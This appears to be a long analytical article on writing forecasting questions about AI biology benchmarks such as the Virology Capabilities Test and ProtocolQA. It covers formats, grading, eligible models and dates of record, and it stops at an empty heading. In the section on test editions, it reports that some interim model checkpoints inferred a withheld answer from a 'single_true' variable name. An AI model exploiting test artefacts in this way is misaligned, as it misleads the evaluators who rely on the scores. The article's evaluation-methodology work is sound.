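# AI biology milestones in forecasting questions: which models, tools and test conditions count

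## What a biology capability milestone is, and why test conditions decide it

A biology capability milestone is a stated level of AI performance on a biology test that forecasters treat as an event to predict. A typical example is an AI system matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Interest in these milestones comes from a worry about biological weapons, since an AI system that can coach a scientist through a failed experiment might also coach someone who wants to start an epidemic. Researchers ask forecasters about test scores to assess this risk before an epidemic happens.

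A forecasting question asks how likely an event is to happen by some date. Its resolution criterion is the written rule for what evidence settles the question, and by when. The resolver is the person or body that applies this rule and declares the outcome. On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, only administrators can resolve questions. Under its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, the site rejects most questions that would take them more than about 15 minutes to resolve. The guidelines also include a check, named after psychologist Philip Tetlock's "clairvoyance test", of whether someone who could see the future would be able to answer the question without first asking what the author meant.

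"Will Waymo expand to London?" fails that check. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* lists three readings, in which the driverless-car company announces a service, obtains a testing permit, or carries its first paying passenger. These events could be months apart. Careful question writers make similar mistakes. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that about 8% of Metaculus questions are annulled, meaning that no outcome is declared. They also had an expert forecaster resolve by hand 100 questions written by their AI system. Three should have been annulled because data was missing, and for two of those, the only sources the criterion allowed did not publish the required figure. Biology milestones can fail in the same way, because somebody has to run the test and then choose to publish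 the score.

### Why forecasters use a test score

Deliberate epidemics are too rare to be used for grading forecasts. If the true risk is 0.3% a year, the chance of a decade without one is 0.997^10, or about 97%. If the risk is 1.5% a year, the chance is 0.985^10, or about 86%. Ten years without such an epidemic would therefore favour the lower forecast over the higher by odds of only 1.13 to 1. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, cites earlier work on terrorism for the same point, that checking predictions of rare attacks against the past yields little information. A forecast about a test score avoids this problem because a resolver can grade it once someone runs the test.

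Getting from a test score to an estimate of risk is a separate step that rests largely on judgement. Righetti notes that if a study found AI enabled 10% more science graduates to synthesise an influenza virus, someone would still have to work out how much more likely a major epidemic had become. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, say that a poor score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous because these tests leave out much of what makes real laboratory work hard.

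Two later experiments show how much results can differ between computer-based tasks and laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that people with limited training in biology reached or passed expert level on computer-based tasks when they had help from a large language model (LLM). *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a randomised trial of laboratory work that the nonprofit Active Site ran with 153 novices over eight weeks. Of those with internet access alone, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who also had LLMs from mid-2025. These percentages are consistent with five people in the first group and four in the second, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It does rule out the large benefit that forecasters expected,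 since their median predictions were 12% without LLMs and 27% with them.

### What exactly sits the test

A test score belongs to a whole arrangement of software and procedure, and four terms are needed to describe it.

The model is the trained AI itself. ChatGPT is an app that runs on a model, and OpenAI can replace that model while the app looks the same. A checkpoint is one fixed, saved version of a model. Later versions may have the same name even though the model has changed.

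A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps. Elicitation is broader and covers everything testers do to draw out a model's best performance, including prompts, tools, repeated attempts, time to reason and further training. The same model can perform better on a test when testers give it a better scaffold, more attempts or more time to reason.

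Readers of a published score often cannot tell how hard the testers tried to elicit the model's best performance. When Ho and Berg reviewed the biological risk evaluations of eight AI companies in June 2025, they found that the reports often omitted which elicitation methods the testers had used and whether those methods were sufficient, though such details seem unlikely to help an attacker.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

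The best-known milestone is based on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. It has 322 questions about practical virology, 221 of them with an image. Each describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next, and testers can pose it in open-ended or multiple-choice form. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited these without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio then discarded any that non-experts could answer with a web search. SecureBio wanted to capture tacit knowledge, which researchers learn from colleagues rather than textbooks. Every technique in the test is a standard method with everyday beneficial uses, and SecureBio left out some material it judged too hazardous.

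SecureBio gave virologists questions chosen to fit their declared specialities, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the leading model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test. Those scores come from different sets of questions, so a better comparison is between o3 and each virologist on the questions that virologist answered. On that measure, o3 beat 94% of the virologists. A high score means close agreement with the consensus of a few experts per question, and SecureBio noticed some questions on which AI systems' answers consistently differed from the answer key.

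Ho and Berg considered VCT substantially more informative about real risk than the two other public tests that AI companies most often reported, because it focuses on tacit knowledge. Not everyone can use it, though; the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes the dataset as available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. A forecasting site administrator who has only 15 minutes won't run the test and has to rely on a score that someone else produced.

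### A milestone that arrived early

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey that made VCT a widely reported milestone. The institute called it the largest study yet of expert views on how LLMs might enable the use of biological weapons. The respondents were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist "superforecasters", whom the institute invited because of their records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% held doctorates.

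The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that probability would change in thirteen scenarios about what LLMs could do. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert started at 0.3% and went up to 1.5% if AI matched the top team of virologists on VCT. Some other capabilities produced rises of similar size, and the superforecasters' answers resembled the experts'. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, the median expert gave 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also had protections against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

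Respondents also estimted when each capability would arrive. The median respondent chose a date after 2030 for the VCT milestone, according to the abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The researchers then ran a baselining study to measure the human score that an AI has to reach, and found that LLMs had already crossed the threshold, with o3 doing so in April 2025. TIME, which had early access to the study, reported that the institute collected its forecasts between December 2024 and February 2025, about two months before that date.

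This is largely a case of experts underestimating AI, but it also shows how much a milestone's date depends on its wording. SecureBio calculated that the first model to beat the median individual virologist on VCT was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, ten months before the survey began. The survey's milestone set a higher bar, the best of five teams. The two results on the same test came fourteen months apart. TIME's article confused the two, taking SecureBio's finding that AI could outperform individual virologists as proof that AI had met the survey's condition about a team.

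The institute's wording is also ambiguous. Its text refers to AI "matching" the top team, but the caption of its timing chart refers to the date when AI will "outperform" that team, which would exclude a tie. The captions also differ on what must happen in the first quarter of 2026 to meet the condition attached to the 1.5%. In the institute's online post, the evaluation takes place in that quarter; in the summary memo that the Forecasting Research Institute issued under the study's title, AI achieves the result in that quarter. April 2025 falls outside the window on either reading. The institute's ruling is sensible, because an earlier result is presumably no less worrying than a later one, but a strict resolver could have asked for a new test in 2026.

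Neither summary specifies which models were eligible, what tools they could use or how many attempts they had, and neither gives the winning team's score in its text. Without that score, a reader cannot tell how comfortably o3 passed. The missing conditions hardly matter if the margin was wide, but if it was only a point or two, a web browser or a second attempt could have decided the ruling.

A later survey gives another reason for caution about the conditional forecast. If meeting the milestone moves expert opinion from 0.3% to 1.5%, surveys after April 2025 should show the increase. The institute surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists alongside the Active Site trial, after SecureBio had published o3's score. Their median forecast for a comparable outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% among those who answered a second time after seeing the trial's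 results. The comparison is rough because the panels were separate and the later survey's definition also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. Many respondents may not have heard of the VCT result, or they may have found it less alarming than the hypothetical version once they saw which model passed and how. The institute told TIME that it planned to survey the original experts again, which would be a better check.

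### A milestone that was only "likely" met

The institute wrote that another capability, strong AI performance on long-form questions about biological threats, had "likely" been reached as well. That wording is reasonable for a researcher but doesn't help a resolver, who has to declare Yes or No or annul the question. The phrase "strong performance" also contains no number. Long-form answers run to paragraphs, so a score depends on who marks them and against what standard. The summaries also use two names for the test, "long-form biorisk questions" and "long-form biothreat creation questions".

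Wording of roughly this kind would have forced an answer:

> This question resolves Yes if, by 31 March 2026, SecureBio publishes a score of 80% or more for any publicly available model on the 1 December 2024 version of the named question set. Two biologists who do not work for the model's developer must grade each answer against the set's written marking scheme. If SecureBio publishes no such score by that date, the question resolves No.

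The 80%, the evaluator and the dates are placeholders, but it matters that the author picks them before anyone has seen a result. A drawback of the last sentence is that the question would resolve No if a single organisation published nothing, even if every leading model could pass. Some authors would prefer to annul the question in that case. Under either rule, the resolver would not have had to interpret "likely".

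The Metaculus question *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* takes a different way to a clear answer. It asks whether, by the end of 2025, OpenAI will have reported a system that rates at least "High" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats before any safeguards are added. The title fixes these terms but leaves the choice of tests, and the effort put into them, to OpenAI. The question would be easy to resolve, but a Yes would be evidence of OpenAI's judgement as much as of any fixed level of skill.

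### Five choices

An author who wants a milestone to stand for a definite level of skill has five things to fix in the criterion.

1. The test version. This includes the set of questions, the scoring rule and the human score that serves as the bar. On VCT, the choice between a median virologist and the best of five teams moved the date by fourteen months.
2. The model. The criterion may name one checkpoint or admit any model, and it has to settle whether a model that exists only inside a company counts.
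3. The safeguards. A model that refuses to discuss a virus may lose marks on questions it could have answered, so the author has to choose between the version that ordinary users get and one with some protections removed.
4. The elicitation. Prompts, tools, scaffold, number of attempts and reasoning time all belong here, and company reports often leave them out.
5. The source of the score. Ho and Berg argue that AI companies have an incentive to under-report dangerous capabilities or to test for them too lightly. Outside evaluators may deserve more trust on that count, but they often lack access to the newest models before release, so a criterion that accepts only their scores may have to wait for them.

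## Fixing the test version, answer format and scoring rule

AI companies and outside evaluators have published Virology Capabilities Test scores from two answer formats and more than one set of questions, and two published scores for the same model can be 15 points apart. A forecasting question that names only the test leaves the resolver to choose between these scores after the fact.

### Two formats for one virology test

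When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, its safety report included a VCT score from a single-select format, in which the model picks the one correct option. SecureBio recommends a multiple-response format, in which the model sees several statements and must pick all the true ones. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compare results from the two formats in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*

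| Test conditions | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: single-select, early question set | 59% | 59% |
| SecureBio: multiple-response | 35% | 44% |

o3 scored no better than o1, an earlier model, in OpenAI's figures, but nine points higher in SecureBio's. A forecasting question on whether o3 would beat o1 on VCT would therefore have resolved No using OpenAI's figures and Yes using SecureBio's. OpenAI was not ignoring a published rule, because SecureBio's recommendation came out after the o3 report.

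Lucky guesses account for part of the gap between the formats. On a single-select question with five options, a model that picks at random is right 20% of the time. In multiple-response form, it has to accept or reject each of the five statements. If it must pick at least one, there are 2^5 − 1 = 31 possible selections, so a random selection is right about 3% of the time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, VCT questions have between four and ten statements, so the chance of a lucky guess ranges from 1 in 15 to 1 in 1,023.

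Lucky guesses can't explain the whole gap between the two formats, though. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses among five options on the rest, its single-select score is k + (1 − k)/5. A score of 59% then means k is about 49%, still well above o1's 35% in the other format.

The rest probably comes from partial knowledge. A model that is sure of the one right option can ignore the other four, but a model that has to judge all five statements gets no credit if it misjudges one. If it judges each statement correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the question right with probability p^5. A success rate of 81% per statement gives 35% per question, which is o1's score, and 85% gives 44%, which is o3's. An improvement of four points per statement therefore adds nine points per question. By the same calculation, the virologists' score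 of 22.1% would correspond to judging about 74% of statements correctly. These numbers are rough, because real questions vary in their number of statements and errors on the same question tend to cluster.

Reed and colleagues suggest that the single-select format may also have saturated, meaning that scores had stopped rising while models were still improving. A score of 59% looks low for a ceiling, but errors or disputes in an answer key can keep models from reaching 100% on any test. Chance, or something about the early question set, could also have hidden a modest gain, so saturation is a plausible but unproven explanation for the tie.

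Format matters even more when the milestone involves a human score. SecureBio's virologists scored 22.1% in the multiple-response format. Comparing that with o3's single-select score of 59% gives the model a lead of 37 points, but its lead in the matching format is 22. This is an easy mistake to make. Google DeepMind also used single-select in its Gemini 2.5 Pro report and gave no human score. When Reed and colleagues added one to its chart, they had to warn readers that it came from the harder multiple-response version.

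### Question sets that share a name

The questions have changed as well. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) describes a set of 350 virology questions from SecureBio. By September, OpenAI was using 322. If the smaller set is a subset of the larger, a model that scores 50% on the 322 could score from 46% to 54% on the 350, depending on its answers to the other 28. SecureBio's April 2026 assessment of GPT-5.5 reported separate results for the full test and for a text-only subset, which should have about 101 questions.

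Some names are close enough to cause trouble. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has one section on the "Virology Capabilities Test (VCT)" and another on "Biosecurity VCT". A criterion that refers to "the VCT score in the Grok 4.6 card" could mean either, and the biosecurity version may use a selection of questions that doesn't match SecureBio's test. (The same card abbreviates a legal test to LAB and also includes a biology test called LAB-Bench.)

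Websites that collect scores from elsewhere can make this worse. LLM Stats' *Virology Capabilities Test* (VCT) page lists a single model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking, with a self-reported 61%. The page classes VCT as a benchmark for text models, although most of its questions have images. The 61% is higher than any score in SecureBio's tests, where the best model as of April 2026 was GPT-5.5, with 52.0%, and GPT-6 Astra raised the record to 57.8% in September. The 61% most likely comes from an easier format or a different set of questions. A resolver in a hurry could use it to declare a 60% milestone met long before any model reached that level in SecureBio's tests.

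Sources also differ on the human score. In February, OpenAI called 22.1% the median expert's score. In September, it called the same figure the mean and adopted a higher bar of 31%, its estimate of an 80th-percentile expert's score. A chart SecureBio published in December gives an expert baseline of 21.6%. Leading models now score so far above all these numbers that the differences hardly matter, but they would have mattered in 2024. A question that uses "expert level" as its bar should state it as a number.

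### When the test gets a new edition

SecureBio now runs a revised edition, VCT-v2, alongside the original. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes VCT-v2 as more resistant to shortcuts, which are ways of reaching the right answer without the knowledge the test is meant to measure.

OpenAI found a shortcut in one of its tests, in which the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Only one protein in each set did, and OpenAI deliberately withheld that fact from the model. Some interim checkpoints inferred this from a variable name in the test software that contained "single_true". OpenAI has since retired the test.

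So far the new edition of VCT has barely changed the scores of OpenAI's leading models. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8% on the original and 57.7% on VCT-v2, and SecureBio reports about 61% on both for GPT-6.2 Astra. Either these models gained little from the shortcuts that SecureBio removed, or the new edition is easier in some other way that offsets their removal. A model from another company could still lose several points if it relies more on those shortcuts.

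Suppose a question opened before VCT-v2 existed and asks whether any model will reach 65% on "VCT" by a certain date. A model then scores 66% on the original and 63% on the revision. A resolver who uses the original because it was the only edition when the question opened would say Yes, while one who thinks the author wanted the best available measure would say No. Accepting either edition gives every model two chances to pass. Accepting only the original is simpler, but there could be no scores for newer models if evaluators stop using it.

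The best fix is to name the edition and say in advance when a successor may replace it. A successor could reasonably qualify if the same models get nearly the same scores on both editions. This test works for a milestone set at a fixed percentage score, but less well for one such as beating the best team of virologists, because those virologists answered the original questions and might have scored differently on the new ones.

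### ProtocolQA as a choice and as a written answer

ProtocolQA, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests whether a model can find faults in laboratory protocols. Each question contains a published protocol with a serious error added and a description of the disappointing result, and the model must say how to fix the procedure. ProtocolQA began as a multiple-choice test.

In that format, AI systems had almost caught up with experts by mid-2025. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports scores of 76.9% for DeepSeek-R1-0528, an openly downloadable Chinese model, and 73.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, against 79.0% for experts. The lab's sample question has five options, so blind guessing would earn about 20%, and the weakest of the 18 models tested scored 19.4%. The published percentages fit a set of 108 questions. If that was the number, DeepSeek-R1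 got only two or three fewer right than the experts.

OpenAI rewrote 108 of the questions to require a short written answer. It gave this version to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience, whose median score was 42%. The company's usual threshold is higher, at 54%. Different people took the two versions, so the drop from 79% doesn't isolate the effect of the format. Guessing explains little of the drop, because correcting for guessing among five options only lowers the 79% to about 74%. A more likely reason is that recognising a good fix in a list is easier than thinking of one.

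The written version is hard for models too. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 41.36% for GPT-6 Astra, or 45.37% after adjusting for questions the model refused. Both scores are well below 54%. The adjusted score beats the median scientist's 42%, but the unadjusted score falls short of it by less than one question.

Relying on second-hand scores is risky. For example, a figure of 43.8% is in circulation for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI wrote in that model's system card that all the models it compared scored below both the 54% and the median scientist's 42%. One of these claims must be wrong, and which one determines whether the model reached a milestone set at the median scientist's score. OpenAI has also changed its description of the 54%. In February it called this the "consensus" expert baseline, which normally means the score that experts get when they pool their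 answers. In September it called it the 80th percentile, which only about one expert in five exceeds.

The choice of test can reverse the order of the models. Shanghai AI Lab also ran BioLP-Bench, another test of finding faults in protocols, in which the model has to write down the mistake that would make the experiment fail and ignore harmless changes. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 45.1%, human experts 38.4% and DeepSeek-R1 20.9%. On multiple-choice ProtocolQA, DeepSeek-R1 had scored 12 points higher than o4-mini. If a forecasting question had asked whether an AI could match experts at spotting faults in protocols, the lab's report would have supported Yes on BioLP-Bench and a narrow No on ProtocolQA.

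### Who or what marks the answers

A simple program can mark a multiple-choice test, but marking written answers takes judgement, so evaluators often use a second language model as an automated grader. On BioLP-Bench, the grader compares each answer with the original and altered versions of the protocol. For World Class Bio, a set of 96 open questions, SecureBio uses a marking scheme that lists what an answer must and must not contain.

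Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in the RAND study *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, concluded that their grader needed more rigorous checks before anyone could be sure how well it worked. Even small error rates can matter when a score is close to the milestone. Suppose that 52% of a model's answers are correct, and that the grader wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers and wrongly accepts 10% of incorrect ones. The reported score is 0.52 × 0.95 + 0.48 × 0.10, or 54.2%, which passes a 54% milestone. If the two error rates are swapped, the reported score is 49.2%.

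Scores can also be hard to interpret when a model supplies the answer key. OpenAI used to test whether its models could design DNA sequences that bind to particular proteins, and it scored the designs with prediction software called BPNet. It is retiring that test partly because it expects it to become harder to tell whether a model has improved at biology or has learned to copy BPNet's mistakes. Where laboratory measurements exist, they are a better answer key for a milestone about real skill.

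A criterion for a written test should therefore name the grading model and its version and require some comparison with human markers. The reporting checklist that Reed and colleagues applied also lists these details for developers to report.

### Private questions and worn-out tests

Keeping questions private stops models from learning the answers in training. OpenAI, for example, has never published the 60 questions on tacit knowledge it wrote with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. But outsiders can't tell what a private test measures or whether its owner has changed it. Reed and colleagues cite a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. Without a sample question, they couldn't tell whether the set tested the recall of facts or something closer to planning. With so few questions, each one also changes the score by about three percentage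 points.

Public tests have the opposite weakness. Ho and Berg found that the publicly described biorisk tests had all saturated rapidly. However, a test can be called saturated because models have overtaken experts and still separate one model from another. On VCT, for example, the best score has risen by about 17 points since o3's result.

*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses item response theory to look for tasks that still separate models. This statistical method estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. In a common form of the theory, the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1 and two models' abilities differ by one unit, their chances are 50%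 and 73% on a question pitched at the weaker model's level. On a question four units easier, their chances are 98.2% and 99.3%, so the answers provide almost no information about which model is better.

They found that many tasks in biology benchmarks are no longer informative, but some remain useful. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risks. An overall score can hide these gains. For example, if every leading model solves the same 240 questions on a 300-question test, a rise from 20% to 50% on the other 60 increases the overall score only from 84% to 90%.

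This is a good argument for basing a milestone on the hard questions alone, as long as someone publishes the list before the forecasting question opens. Otherwise a resolver could pick the subset that gives the answer they prefer. Forecasting question writers should also check that a test is likely to stay in use until the resolution date. OpenAI is considering retiring both the Gryphon questions and TroubleshootingBench, a set of 156 written questions on laboratory errors, because they seem close to saturation. If it does, a long-running forecasting question about either test might have no new scores to resolve on.

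### Wording that fixes the test

SecureBio has a public dashboard with its scores for models from nine companies, which gives a VCT criterion an obvious place to point. The 70% and the two-point tolerance below are placeholders:

> "VCT" means the original edition of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, with all 322 questions and their images. Scores on the text-only subset, on "Biosecurity VCT" or on any other selection do not count. The test must use the multiple-response format, and a model earns credit for a question only if it selects every true statement and no false one. The milestone is a score of 70% or more on SecureBio's public dashboard. If SecureBio stops testing new models on the original edition, a VCT-v2 score counts instead, but only if SecureBio has published scores on both editions for at least two models and each model's two scores are within two points of each other.

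A written test needs a clause about marking as well:

> "ProtocolQA" means the 108 open-ended questions that OpenAI adapted from FutureHouse's multiple-choice test. The milestone is a score of 54% or more, whatever OpenAI calls that figure. An automated grader may mark the answers if OpenAI names the grading model and version, and if two biologists each mark the same 50 randomly chosen answers and agree with the grader on at least 45.

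The check on the grader is demanding, and a question author may doubt that any developer will publish one. If so, it is better to drop the check and set the threshold at least five points away from any score models seem likely to get soon, so that grading errors are less likely to decide the outcome.

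## Deciding which models count, and on what date

SecureBio often tests models before the public can use them, so a forecasting question that relies on its scores has to specify whether an unreleased model counts. It also needs a date of record, the date on which the milestone counts as met. This could be the date of the test, the model's release or the score's publication. SecureBio published its summary for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra five weeks after first getting access to the model.

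### Five levels of access

| Who can use the model | What a passing score shows | Who can check it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, free of charge | People can use the ability | Any evaluator with the questions | The free model may be well behind the developer's best |
| Anyone who pays | People with some money can use the ability | Any evaluator with the questions | Several tiers or versions may share a name |
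| Customers the developer has vetted | The ability exists and a few organisations have it | Those customers, if their terms allow it | The terms may rule out biology |
| Outside testers, before release | The ability exists | The testers | The developer may change the model before release |
| The developer's own staff | The ability exists, if the developer measured it properly | Nobody outside the company | The developer decides whether anyone hears about it |

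Downloadable models such as DeepSeek-R1 are the easiest to check, because a saved copy never changes and the developer can't take it back. Chat apps are harder to check because users of the same app may get different models. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT on 6 August 2026, free users got one new model and Plus and Pro subscribers got another, according to the update's safety report, *GPT-5.6* (OpenAI, 2026).

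Many leading models cost money. OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra to ChatGPT subscribers and software developers (Keverenge, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives the developer price as $40 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output. If the model wrote 10,000 tokens for each of VCT's 322 questions, one run would cost about $130, so the price would not stop an evaluator who already had the questions. The question writer still has to specify which tier counts, because SecureBio measured 63.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro and 56.2% for the standard GPT-5.2 on World Class Bio, with refused questions excluded for both.

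Vetted customers may be unable to check a model's biology score. In April 2026 Anthropic offered a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners, including the bank JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the terms of access restrict the model to cybersecurity work, so the bank may be unable to run VCT on it, although a run would cost about $400 at the listed price. According to HLTH (2026), a later model, Claude Mythos 5, also went to selected biology researchers. They would be better placed to test it.

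Outside testers get access to models before release, but often only briefly. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026, and the model's 52.0% on VCT came from the second of two pre-release checkpoints. Outsiders can also check very little about some early tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a secret exercise in which two experts in pandemic science probed a variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off. OpenAI published only their overall verdict, that the model was weak at coming up with new biological threats. It said the details could be dangerous, which is a good reason to withhold them, but a milestone based on this exercise would have only a couple of sentences as evidence.

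Developers sometimes publish results for models that only their own staff and testers can use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, announced that the company's unreleased Astra model had reached the highest level on its scale of cybersecurity risk. GPT-6 Astra came out later that month.

### Public models only, or any model

Counting only public models keeps a question focused on the danger that prompted it, because someone who wants help with a virus can't get it from an unreleased model. A public release also has a visible date, and several evaluators can test the model and catch a mistaken score. If internal models counted, a developer could try dozens of experimental versions and announce the one that passed, even if it never intended to sell that version.

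The best argument for counting any model, released or not, is that developers have most reason to hold a model back when its abilities look dangerous, which is also when forecasters most want to know about it. If a company built a model that could coach a novice through making a virus but did not release it, a question limited to public models would resolve No, and a reader might be reassured. Restricted models also carry some risk, since employees can misuse them and outsiders can steal them. Anthropic lists security controls against theft among its safeguards for Mythos Preview.

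Nobody outside the AI companies can rule out a hidden model, so a resolver can never be sure that no AI system anywhere has passed. In practice, a question about "any model" covers only models whose scores somebody publishes. Forecasters therefore have to predict whether a passing score will be published, as well as whether a model can pass.

A question meant to give early warning should probably count any model for which a named evaluator publishes a score, despite that drawback. Only public models should count if the question is about what attackers can use. It is better to ask these as two separate questions than to combine them.

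### One assessment, seven possible dates

Suppose a question asks whether an OpenAI model will beat GPT-6 Astra's 57.8% on VCT by 15 November 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra is the only candidate. SecureBio tested four variants of that model and plotted them at about 59% to 62%, so all of them passed and only the date matters. (The question has to be limited to OpenAI because the same chart has Claude Opus 5.5 at about the same height.)

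| Event used as the date of record | Date in 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio gets access | 26 October | Yes |
| SecureBio runs the test | Between 26 October and 13 November | Yes |
| SecureBio gives OpenAI preliminary findings | 30 October | Yes |
| OpenAI supplies updated launch configurations | 6 November | Yes |
| SecureBio gives OpenAI its final report | 13 November | Yes |
| OpenAI releases the model | 17 November | No |
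| SecureBio publishes its summary | 2 December | No |

The access date is a poor choice because no score exists yet on that day. The test run date is closest to when someone learned what the model could do, but SecureBio's summary doesn't give it. The range in the table assumes that SecureBio had finished its VCT runs by the time it delivered the final report.

The findings were still private on 15 November, and SecureBio's summary didn't appear until 2 December. Under the rules that give Yes, a resolver who declared No on 16 November would then have had to reverse the decision. A question that uses the test date therefore needs a waiting period before anyone resolves it.

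The publication date is the easiest to apply, but it depends on the evaluator's workload. SecureBio published its summary 15 days after the launch, so forecasters using this rule would partly be predicting how quickly its staff would write up the results. The delay can be longer. The Forecasting Research Institute dates o3 meeting its VCT milestone to April 2025, but did not announce this until July.

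Release dates are usually public, and SecureBio's charts plot each score against the model's release date. A resolver who takes a milestone's date from one of these charts is using the release rule, perhaps without noticing. But some models are released in stages. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, and published OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) for the broad release on 9 July. A question about models "released by 30 June" could therefore be read to include or exclude GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to enterprise customers with what it calls Daybreak access and promised it to ordinary subscribers "in the coming days", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*.

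For a question limited to public models, this wording would settle most such cases:

> A model counts from the first day any adult in the United States can use it, free or at a published price, without applying for approval. That day is the date of record. SecureBio must publish the model's score no later than 60 days after the question closes.

The 60 days are a placeholder meant to give SecureBio plenty of time. If a question allows unreleased models, the publication date is safer to use, because outsiders can't easily verify what happened inside a company on a given day.

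### Mythos Preview and the nine-week gap

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. The company announced the model on 7 April and said that it would not make it generally available. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, the first model of the same class that the public could use, as Nolan reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). A question that closed on 31 May would therefore have resolved Yes only if it counted restricted models. The exact name in the question also matters, because Claude Fable 5 and Mythos Preview are different models.

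Anthropic held Mythos Preview back largely because the model is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company judged, with substantial uncertainty, that catastrophic risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would have stayed low even after a general release. A question about biology can therefore resolve months late because of cybersecurity concerns.

For biology, even 9 June may be too early. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards redirect certain biology queries to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. The public could use a Mythos-class model from 9 June, but not necessarily for the kind of question in VCT. A question author who wants the date when people could use the ability should require a score from the production version, the model that ordinary users get.

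### The o3 that OpenAI announced and the o3 it released

OpenAI announced o3's results on 20 December 2024 (SiliconANGLE, 2024) and released the model on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. The released model differed from the one that produced the December scores.

The best evidence comes from ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract puzzles unrelated to biology. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the December version of o3 scored 75.7% within the test's usual spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. The nonprofit tested the public version in April and reported in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) that it scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort the model returned answers to only 37 of 100 tasks, so ARC Prize kept that result off its leaderboard.

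OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the public o3 was a different model from the one tested in December. It had tuned the public model for chat and other products, and offered less computing per question than it had used in December. The scores don't show how much of the drop came from the change of model and how much from the reduced computing. Either way, a question on whether "o3" would reach 75% on ARC-AGI-1 would have resolved Yes on the December result, but No if only the public version counted.

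OpenAI already had a model called o3 in December 2024, but that version could read only text, so dating o3's VCT milestone to that month as well would be hard to defend. Unless it guessed at VCT's questions with images, the December version could not have scored above 101 out of 322 (31%), well short of the public model's 44%.

### When the name stays and the model changes

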